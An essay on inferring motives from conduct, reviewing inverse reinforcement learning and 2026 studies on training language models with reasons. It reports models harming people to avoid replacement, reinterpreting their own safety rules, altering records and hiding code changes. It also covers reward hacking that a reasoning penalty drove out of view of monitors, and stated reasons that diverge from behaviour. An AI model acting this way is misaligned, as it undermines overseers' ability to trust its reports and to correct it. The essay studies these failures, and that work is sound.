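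*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for narrowing down the possible reward functions using several imperfect demonstrators. The method assumes a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible conduct. Each demonstrator's behaviour rules out the reward functions under which they would fall short by more than their limit. Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of reward functions that remain. With enough variety among the demonstrators, this set can come close to the one a perfect demonstrator would leave, even if none of them is nearly perfect. Experiments in a grid world and in fine-tuning a language model fitted the theory.

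Such a limit would settle the dispute about the shopkeeper. If half his sales are unseen and each honest sale is worth 1 to him, he averages 0.5 out of a possible 1. A researcher who knew that he never falls more than 0.1 short of the maximum could rule out that he values honesty but is weak. But she would already have to know how weak he is to know this. The method also fails to rule out a constant reward, under which everyone's conduct is perfect, so Kim and colleagues add further rules to avoid choosing it.

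### What speech adds

The shopkeeper could simply tell people what he values. Leike and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning makes no use of such statements, although speech is often far more efficient than action. Someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can say so much more easily than they can show it by making coffee at eight for several days.

If the shopkeeper confesses in private that he is ashamed of cheating strangers, most listeners will take this as evidence that he is weak rather than selfish. But confessing is also behaviour, so a policy that covers all his behaviour includes his confessions, and Theorem 1 still applies to it. A profit-seeker might confess because customers more readily forgive a cheat who seems ashamed. Listeners learn something from the confession only because they assume that people usually try to tell the truth about themselves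 and have some idea of what it is. Leike and colleagues doubt the second assumption, since people are often unaware of many of their own preferences.

The reply is still strong in practice, because the assumption that people are mostly sincere is much easier to check than a complete theory of human error. Researchers can compare what people say with facts they can confirm, such as the weights on the scales, and then give some credit to what the same people say about their values.

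### When a known bias makes inference easier

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased demonstrator can reveal more about their values than a perfectly rational one, if the researcher knows the bias.

They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including random mistakes, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. Simulation let them know each person's true reward function, which nobody knows for a real person. In small artificial environments with 64 possible reward functions, they calculated how much probability an ideal observer would give to the true one after watching the person act. With enough data, the observer gave it more probability when the person had one of seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at some strength, than when the person was perfectly rational.

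In one driving simulation, each driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whichever function they had. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed overtook by leaving the road, while the others merged. An observer who gave each function an equal chance would start with a loss of 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. Watching the far-sighted drivers reduced this only to 1.383, while watching the short-sighted ones reduced it to 0.690, about as much as ruling out two of the four functions.

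Chan and colleagues also prove that in some environments a person's behaviour reveals nothing about his values if he is rational, but reveals them completely if he is irrational in a suitable way.

The advantage disappears when the researcher has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues found that assuming a systematically biased person makes only random mistakes can give worse results than ignoring his behaviour altogether. In a grid world, for instance, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because he doesn't see the larger one further off. An observer who assumes random mistakes concludes that he likes the small reward nearly as much as the larger one. In many cases, however, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed random mistakes.

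This is encouraging for researchers who study human error, but it does not solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise. Chan and colleagues give the observer a planner that is correct or nearly so, whereas the observer in Theorem 1 must infer both the planner and the values from the same conduct. Chan and colleagues also have not tested the approach on real people, who combine many biases at once.

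A researcher could also look inside the person for the planner, the process that turns values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and be estimating the odds from the cards. Or she may be attracted to him and want him to win, and be judging from his confidence that he will.

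In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same act. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This requires knowing what the program's variables stand for, and it is far harder to know what activity in a brain stands for.

### From a reward function to a motive

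Suppose researchers overcame all these difficulties and established that an honest sale is worth 20 coins more to the shopkeeper than a dishonest one. They could predict that he would refuse to cheat for 19 coins but would do it for 21. They would still not know why he values honesty that much. He may think he owes it to his customers, take pride in being honest, or believe that God is watching.

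A more detailed reward function can separate some of these motives. Barbara Herman's sympathetic helper would carry the heavy box even if it contained stolen art, so a function that rewards all helping fits the helper better than one that rewards helping only when it is right. But if pride and duty lead to the same acts in every situation, as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a single reward function describes both equally well.

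Reward functions also add motives together. Of the 20 coins, 12 might come from a sense of duty and 8 from affection for his regular customers. Sales to strangers, for whom he has no affection, could help researchers estimate the two parts. Those estimates would show whether duty would have been enough without the affection, which is the question in Henson's fitness report. Herman's question, which of the two motives he acted on when he served a friend, would remain open because the answer does not depend on how strong each motive was.

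Giving duty a score at all raises a further difficulty. If honesty is worth 20 coins to the shopkeeper, then cheating for 21 is rational by his own standards. But a man who thinks he must not cheat would see the same act as a failure. An engineer could predict that this man will cheat for 21 coins either by giving honesty an enormous score and treating the lapse as an error in his planner, or by giving honesty a score of 20 and treating the cheating as a rational choice.

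## Training language models on good conduct and on the reasons for it

A developer can write down a shopkeeper's reason for being honest, which a reward function cannot represent, and train a language model on it along with examples of honest conduct. In May 2026, two groups that included researchers at Anthropic published experiments on how much difference including the reasons makes.

### Constitutions that give reasons

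Anthropic had already decided to give reasons when it replaced Claude's earlier constitution, a list of standalone principles, in January 2026. In the new one, Askell and Carlsmith write that they generally prefer cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, and that they try to explain the rules they do impose. Good judgement can adapt to situations that a rule's author did not foresee, where following the rule rigidly can defeat its purpose.

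They accept that judgement is harder to predict and check than rules. They think clear rules make most sense where mistakes would be very harmful, where a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where people would have an incentive to manipulate a model that lacked firm commitments.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a combination of background values and explicit rules. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trace some of the differences between the two companies' documents to a disagreement about whether to rely more on rules or on judgement. They point out that developers have mostly settled such questions by philosophical argument, and they set out to test them.

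### Two values behind one taste in cheese

The first experiment used a deliberately trivial preference. Suppose a developer wants a model to prefer affordable things to expensive and scarce ones, but has only conversations in which an assistant says which cheeses it likes, such as cream cheese rather than Brie. These tastes could come from valuing affordability, from preferring American things, or from having opinions only about cheese.

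Li and colleagues wrote two specs, their term for documents that describe how a model should behave. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. For each spec, they generated varied documents discussing its contents and used them to train a copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small base model made by Meta. They call this stage "midtraining" because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

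The training documents for *Model Spec Midtraining* describe an assistant that already has the preferences. In the published data, one document is a survey of the food preferences of "Llama", and another is a review of a Californian cheese written in Llama's name.

The researchers then asked the models about subjects that the cheese conversations did not cover. The model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The model trained on the other documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly.

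Li and colleagues' explanation is that the examples leave the intended value open and the earlier documents supply it. Bayes' rule shows how that could work. Suppose that after the affordability documents, a learner assigns three accounts of the assistant the probabilities in the first column below. An assistant with either value states the expected cheese preference with probability 0.95, and one with neither value does so with probability 0.50.

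| What the assistant values | After the documents | After ten cheese examples |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| American things | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.50 | Less than 0.01 |

The cheese examples almost rule out an assistant with neither value, but they leave affordability nine times as likely as the pro-American value, just as it was before. This fits both findings, since the documents determine which value the model adopts and the examples strengthen it. The figures are illustrative, and training does not literally apply Bayes' rule. The examples would fit equally well with an assistant that liked these particular cheeses and had no wider values, so only earlier training could make that explanation less likely.

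Developers face the same ambiguity when they train models to have more useful traits. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an early attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was reasonable by itself, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". The examples were consistent with "always ask" as well as "ask when the request is unclear".

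### From cheese to misconduct

Li and colleagues next tried the method on a safety problem. When language models work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as email, they sometimes act unethically to protect themselves or their goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by causing harm. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges with a user and included no work as an agent.

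The spec for this experiment discussed self-preservation, explaining how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model that knows little about its situation should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

The researchers compared their method with one based on deliberative alignment, in which the fine-tuning examples include written reasoning before each answer but the model gets no documents beforehand. The table gives the rates of misconduct for two Alibaba models.

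| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents and then on examples without written reasoning also did better than training on examples with it. This could help developers who want to read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble and so would rather not train that reasoning directly.

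The advantage depends on how many examples the developer has. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a similar rate of misconduct. Qwen3 needed about 10 times fewer when the examples included written reasoning. But given enough of those examples, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. Misconduct rates were then close to zero with or without them, so the test could no longer reveal a difference. The researchers acknowledge that the method might add little to models that get extensive reasoning training, and that harder tests are needed to find out.

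Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, reran the test on the models that Li and colleagues had released. They measured 3 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 11 per cent for Qwen3, compared with 5 and 7 per cent in the original study. The large effect on Qwen2.5 therefore replicated. On Qwen3, the comparison method again gave 14 per cent, so the documents' advantage was only 3 percentage points.

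### Rules, explanations and more rules

A spec that explains its rules is also longer and more detailed than one that only states them. To test whether the explanations themselves help, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated the rules and what they required. The second added the values and motivations behind each rule. The third broke each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. They gave their Qwen models the same amount of training on each spec.

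Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone, so some of the benefit comes from detail of any kind. Explanations prevented more of what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. The table shows how often policy misuse happened.

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
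| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

An explanation might help here. A shopkeeper who is told only that he must never alter the scales may persuade himself that resting a thumb on the pan does not count. If he knows the rule exists so that customers get what they pay for, that excuse is much harder to believe.

In a later experiment, reported in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found little benefit from giving reasons for rules. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on three constitutions with the same five rules. The first gave no reason for the rules, the second required the model to follow them because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of them from the fifth, which was to favour America. The resulting models differed little in honesty or misconduct. Further training that rewarded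 rule-breaking revealed no consistent difference either, and the models explained their rules away about equally often.

The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest effect. Their value-based constitution also gave an unusual reason for avoiding harm: America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. Kant's merchant reasons in the same way when he charges fair prices to keep his customers. The experiment is good evidence that adding just any reason is not enough, but a reason about the people who might be harmed could work better.

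### Refusals with and without ethical reasoning

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of including reasons in the fine-tuning examples themselves. Most of the experiments with these examples used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on three tests where it could pursue a goal unethically.

The researchers first had Claude generate many scenarios like those in the tests, kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not take the unethical option, and trained the model on them. Misconduct fell only to 15 per cent, even though the training scenarios were very similar to the tests.

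The researchers then generated new responses under temporary instructions. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents in the world, admit uncertainty, be transparent and oppose deception. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the responses. In these responses the assistant still refused, but it was more likely to discuss its ethics and values than to ignore the unethical option. Training on these responses cut misconduct to about 3 per cent. The reasoning about ethics was part of the visible reply because the researchers had switched off the separate reasoning that Claude can do before it answers.

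Their most efficient set of examples looked quite unlike the tests. In it, the user rather than the assistant faces a dilemma. The user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice.

| Training examples for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Correct refusals | 30 million tokens | 15% |
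| Refusals with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

To make the advice examples, Claude wrote a user's question, improved it, and answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution. It then reread the exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it as closely as possible. When the researchers skipped improving the question, misconduct rose to 2 per cent, a rise within the margin of error, but when they skipped the final rewrite, it rose to 19 per cent, nearly as high as without this training.

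On an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a broader range of misconduct than the tests, the model trained on advice also did better overall than models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the tests, hardly ever misbehaved in them. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

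Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have scored perfectly on the original test, on which Claude Opus 4 misbehaved up to 96 per cent of the time. But in later simulated deployments, Anthropic found agents that altered records or hid a change to a program's code.

### Were the examples simply better?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the examples matter more than the actions. But the examples with ethical reasoning may also have been better in other ways, which might account for some of the effect.

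The gain from training on the rewritten answers may not be due to better reasons alone, because the rewriting may also have improved the advice. The original answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, and they probably contained some reasons already, as answers to requests for advice usually do. Training on them still barely helped.

The refusals have a similar problem. In a sample response written under the temporary instructions, the assistant plans to document the situation, object openly to a flawed decision and raise its concerns through proper channels. In a sample written without those instructions, it mainly weighs its goals and the risks before declining to commit sabotage. A model that imitated the first kind of response would learn several useful actions, whether or not it learned the reasons for them.

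The number of examples does not explain the difference, because results were similar when the researchers cut every set to 8,000. General quality does not seem to explain it either. Selecting refusals by a general quality score worked even less well than selecting them for correct conduct, though the researchers think the model that gave those scores was unreliable in such situations.

Varied practice can also improve conduct without any added explanation. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to conversational reinforcement learning tasks. The model never needed to use the tools, but it improved faster on the tests of misconduct. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved conduct on dozens of benchmarks and beyond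 the domains used in training. Teaching the reasons may therefore be one of several ways to make good conduct generalise.

Li and colleagues' experiments are less open to this objection. Both cheese models were fine-tuned on the same examples, so better examples cannot explain why one came to prefer cheap things and the other American ones. The longer set of rules was also the same length as the set with explanations. A similar test of Kutasov and colleagues' refusals would keep the assistant's actions the same but replace its reasons with equally fluent ones unrelated to right and wrong.

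### Reasons or a change of character

Documents about a constitution also describe the character a model is supposed to have. A model may behave well because it is playing a well-behaved character, as Marks and colleagues argued when they compared a language model to an author. If so, the reasons in the documents might help mainly by making that character more vivid.

Several of Kutasov and colleagues' results support this. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the scenario called the AI "Claude" than when it used another name. The researchers suggest that under another name the model partly loses the character that safety training gave it and reverts to behaving like the AIs in dramatic stories from its pretraining data. Many of these stories are science fiction in which the AI behaves badly.

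To change that expectation, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction in which an AI acts in accordance with Claude's constitution. Misconduct fell significantly, even though the stories were not about the situations in the tests. In a larger experiment, training on such stories and documents about the constitution reduced misconduct on one test from 65 to 19 per cent. Many of the later stories narrated the character's inner life as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation, which makes it hard to separate the effects of reasons and character. The researchers are unsure whether these details matter or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would do.

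The cheese experiment has the same ambiguity. Its documents link cheese with affordability, but they also describe Llama as an assistant with particular tastes. When fine-tuning trains the model to express those tastes in cheese, the model may adopt the rest of the character too. For a developer who only wants predictable conduct, this may be as good as learning a reason. But the difference matters for the question of motive, because a model could portray someone who cares about affordability without caring about it itself.

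Documents may also help by bringing a subject to the model's attention, whatever they recommend. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs behave well, another on a similar amount in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three copies to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, with no safety training.

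The first two copies differed as expected on questions close to the documents. In more realistic conversations they mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the third copy. When the three worked as agents, their results did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made AI misconduct more salient, which could have helped the models learn good behaviour later.

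Salience cannot explain why the two cheese models adopted different values, but it could explain part of the general improvement in other studies. Kutasov and colleagues did find that the benefits of their constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless conduct, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems. The two studies also used different documents, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

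### When later examples conflict with the documents

When cheese preferences fit two values equally well, documents can easily influence which value a model learns. Baines and colleagues set a harder test. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, and wrote some documents about clerks who follow a fair set of rules called the Charter and others about clerks who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned models on 8,192 assignments for which both motives lead to the same choice.

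With 190 million tokens of documents, the results resembled those of the cheese experiment. When the two motives required different choices, the model trained on the Charter documents followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose profit 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 (2 per cent) of the fine-tuning examples with examples that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the first model followed the Charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose profit only 46 per cent.

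The 2 per cent figure makes this seem more surprising than it is, because the other 98 per cent of the examples contained no information about the motive. In the fine-tuning examples for the model with the Charter documents, the clerk chose profit every time the two motives conflicted, so an ideal behavioural clone would too. Suppose a Charter-following clerk makes the profitable choice by mistake in 5 per cent of such cases, and a profit-seeking clerk makes it in 95 per cent. Each profitable choice then multiplies the odds that the clerk is profit-seeking by 19, and five are enough to overturn odds of a million to one in favour of the Charter.

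The problem is still serious in practice because fine-tuning data for real models contain mistakes and mixed motives. A developer would find it hard to be sure that fewer than one example in fifty favours the wrong motive.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether models can learn rules from documents when the fine-tuning examples never demonstrate them, by leaving two of the Charter's seven clauses out of those examples. Models given the Charter documents followed the omitted clauses 53 per cent of the time in one case, compared with 19 per cent for models without the documents, and 37 per cent in another, compared with 26 per cent. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions. Some of what models appear to learn from explanations in documents may therefore come from the worked examples that accompany them.

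The researchers ran most conditions only once, in a simple fictional setting, and they expect leading developers have better methods than the public ones used in the study. But other groups have also had mixed results. In Google DeepMind's experiments, examples in conversation form instilled the desired traits robustly. Documents improved most but not all test results, and only after weeks of failed attempts.

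In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented exploiting flaws in tests as acceptable. They hoped this would keep the models from becoming worse in other ways if they later learned to exploit such flaws. The models described such exploits favourably, but still became broadly misaligned after learning to use them. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can predictably steer later learning when they add new associations, but do not easily override associations the model already has. A link between Llama's taste in cheese and its concern for affordability is easier to add because it probably conflicted with little the model had already learned.

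Developers also cannot foresee the effects of teaching a value just by reading its description, because values with similar descriptions may affect a model quite differently. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on single values and measured how this changed their adherence to 66 values taken from Anthropic's constitution. They then tried to predict the changes from how similar the values were. Similarity between written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the changes, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best measures, which compared a model's internal activity when it applied each value, reached 0.45.

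### From a learned reason to a motive

Like experiments that separate people's motives, the cheese experiment tests models on choices where the two candidate values lead to different preferences. If a model fine-tuned only on cheese conversations prefers cheaper transport, it must be choosing based on affordability, or something that closely tracks it, rather than repeating its examples.

Several motives could lead to the same preferences in art, transport and fashion. The model may favour affordable things for the reasons in its documents, or it may predict what the Llama in those documents would choose. It may also give whatever answer it expects a grader to reward, but testing that possibility calls for different experiments.

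Li and colleagues informally describe their goal as a model that does "the right thing for the right reasons". Their results, and those of Kutasov and colleagues, are good evidence that training on reasons can change what a model does in new situations. But a reason can have that effect without becoming the trained model's motive. For example, a shopkeeper's apprentice might learn from a lecture on fairness which prices to charge, then charge them because he wants to keep his job.

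Models can also learn reasons without acting on them. Google DeepMind's early models could recall the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they believe. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

In the trading experiment, the model with the Charter documents usually chose profit after the 164 conflicting examples, but in conversation it endorsed the Charter about as often as before. Its stated reasons would have misled anyone who relied on them to judge its motive. This result doesn't settle whether a model's stated reasons are ever reliable evidence of its motive.

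Baines and colleagues saw something similar when they used reinforcement learning on a model that wrote out its reasoning. The model often used ideas from the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting the documents word for word, but still made the profitable choice. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

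## What a system's stated reasons show about its motive

Stating a reason is a behaviour, so a model can learn to do it by imitation, just as it can learn to quote a fair price. This makes it hard to infer any model's motive from its stated reasons, as with the trading model that endorsed the Charter in conversation and then chose profit.

### Imitating the explanation

Words and conduct can come apart in a clone without any deceit. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of the shopkeepers acted from duty and 60 per cent for the sake of their reputation, and together they were honest in 56 per cent of the sales nobody could check. Suppose a customer asks each of them why he charges fair prices, and 95 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second answer that cheating is wrong. The share who give this answer is:

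0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.92

A clone that fits these records as well as possible will give the noble answer 92 per cent of the time and cheat in 44 per cent of unchecked sales. Its training scored the answers and the sales separately and did not require one to cause the other. A clone that kept track of which shopkeeper it was imitating would do little better, because both groups give the noble answer almost equally often.

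Kant blamed self-love for people's flattering accounts of their own motives. A system trained to imitate people can give similar accounts without any self-love, because it has learned from people who flattered themselves. Later training could strengthen the habit if graders prefer noble explanations to frank ones.

Halper pointed out that Kant's doubts concern only claims to have acted from duty, which suggests that less flattering statements deserve more trust. A shopkeeper who admits that he was thinking of his profits is more believable than one who says he was thinking of his duty, because he wouldn't invent that admission out of vanity. The same should be true of a model, unless its training has rewarded or punished admissions.

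### The facsimile problem

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues gave the objection about imitation a name in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. Their main distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explained it this way to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service.

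The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, her use of it, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. In people, competence often explains performance. The facsimile problem is the difficulty of telling whether a language model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), nothing in a model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer displays.

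Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test is designed to expose imitation. The training data for language models probably includes the standard moral puzzles and commentary on them, so testers need questions that are not in that data and for which guessing what the questioner wants to hear doesn't help. One example from Haas and colleagues is an unusual case of artificial insemination that mixes up how the members of a family are related.

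To confirm that a model responds to the right considerations, testers can change one detail of a scenario at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party, so a competent model should change its answer when that detail is added. It should give the same answer whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. Schröder and colleagues tested this on a small scale with pairs of sentences in which "shame" became "shave". Testers should also vary the wording and format, since some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice.

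May doubts that any current system is morally competent but thinks future ones might be. Even a model that passed all of these tests could have the wrong motive. A merchant who cares only about his reputation has to notice everything about a sale that his neighbours would consider unfair, so his prices would depend on the same details as an honest man's. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) comes closer to the question of motive when it says that an imitator lacks "stable underlying commitments".

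### Testing reasons as well as verdicts

Most evaluations have not examined the reasons models give. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise the field for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgements. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divided moral competence into five abilities. They tested how well six language models and a group of lay people could identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a judgement and say what further information would help.

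In the first experiment, the researchers used 12 cases from published studies. They recruited 590 people to choose the better of two responses on each ability. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five abilities, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

Published cases leave out most of what a real situation contains, so whoever wrote them has already decided what matters. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. The table shows how often an assessor would prefer each model's choice of relevant features to a lay person's, calculated from the study's estimates. A figure of 50 per cent would mean that the model and the lay person performed equally well.

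| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Three of the six models did worse than lay people at noticing what mattered, though none did significantly worse at explaining why the features they had noticed were important. We would expect this pattern from a system that had learned what moral explanations sound like better than it had learned when they apply. But the new cases differed from the old ones in both novelty and clutter, so the experiment can't show which caused the decline. The assessors may also have been reacting to style. They rated professional philosophers no higher than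 lay people on any ability, which suggests either that philosophers have no advantage or that the assessors could not see it. All six models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning traces, or chains of thought, that many newer models write before they answer. They collected 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappetising meal a friend has cooked, or whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. A team of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these dilemmas, each with a weight from −3 (critically harmful to the answer) to +3 (critically important). Another language model then judged which criteria each trace met.

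Across 14 models, the traces met 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations logically. A model's score was almost unrelated to its results in mathematics, coding or general reasoning.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) replied that the benchmark had underestimated the models. They judged that 44 per cent of the criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own standard. When they used language models to rewrite these criteria, the average score for the models' final answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3. They also asked models to do the philosophers' task of listing what a good analysis should contain. Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89 per cent of the philosophers' content, although its ordinary answers had scored 71 on the same cases.

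Zhu and Lazar's results make it hard to deny that models know which considerations matter in a written dilemma. However, the lists from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81 per cent. If such a small model does nearly as well as a leading one, listing considerations may mostly require knowledge that any model picks up in pretraining. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

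Better scoring would not settle the question either, as one of Chiu and colleagues' own checks shows. To make sure the criteria didn't favour one side of a dilemma, they asked two groups of experts to write high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions about the same 30 cases. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A fair test of reasoning should score both sides about equally. But if someone can write an equally good argument for either conclusion, including one they were assigned, the quality of the argument doesn't show that the writer reached the conclusion because of it.

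### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, so the trace might seem more trustworthy than a defence of a decision already made. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reports what led to the answer. They can test this by adding something to the prompt that sways the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. For instance, they can give a model several worked multiple-choice examples in which the first option is always correct. If the model then chooses the first option more often, a faithful trace would mention the pattern.

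Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often changed their answers in response to biased prompts and justified the new answers without mentioning the bias. Lanham and colleagues found the same year that reasoning tended to become less faithful as models became more capable. In 2025 Chua and colleagues studied reasoning models fine-tuned on narrow kinds of malicious behaviour. In some reasoning traces the models planned deception openly, while others contained harmless-sounding justifications that monitors missed. Outsiders often cannot read the full reasoning because companies increasingly encrypt it and publish summaries instead. Panfilov and colleagues found in 2026 that these summaries can misrepresent the reasoning.

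A trace may omit an influence without the model having concealed it. The process that makes the model favour the first option may play no part in producing its explanation, much as a sincere person can fail to notice Kant's "covert incentives". Either way, a reader of the trace would be wrong about what caused the answer.

There is less evidence about moral reasoning. Chiu and colleagues compared the scores of models' traces with the scores of their final answers. The correlation was 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length, and with so few models neither figure was statistically significant. Even a strong correlation would only show that models which write good traces also write good answers. To find out whether a trace affects the answer, researchers would have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

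### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) provides evidence of what happens when training punishes a model for admitting to reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The report analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

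According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during training, which a developer reading the traces might have taken for success. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

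If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the figures per 100 initial hacks are as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while the number the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Since the use of hacking-related words fell much further, the model may have learned to mention its hacks more briefly or in different words. Google also examined a comparable run in which the process that scored the model no longer had access to its reasoning. In that run, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

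By Bayes' rule, a trace that didn't mention hacking was weaker evidence of an honest solution at the end than at the start. Suppose 20 per cent of the solutions were hacks at the start, and the traces of honest solutions never mentioned hacking. A solution whose trace didn't mention hacking would then have had about a 3 per cent chance of being a hack. By the end, with 26 per cent more hacks and a larger share of them not mentioned in their traces, the chance would have been about 11 per cent.

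This was one small run, and researchers can count only the silent hacks they can detect some other way. Still, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

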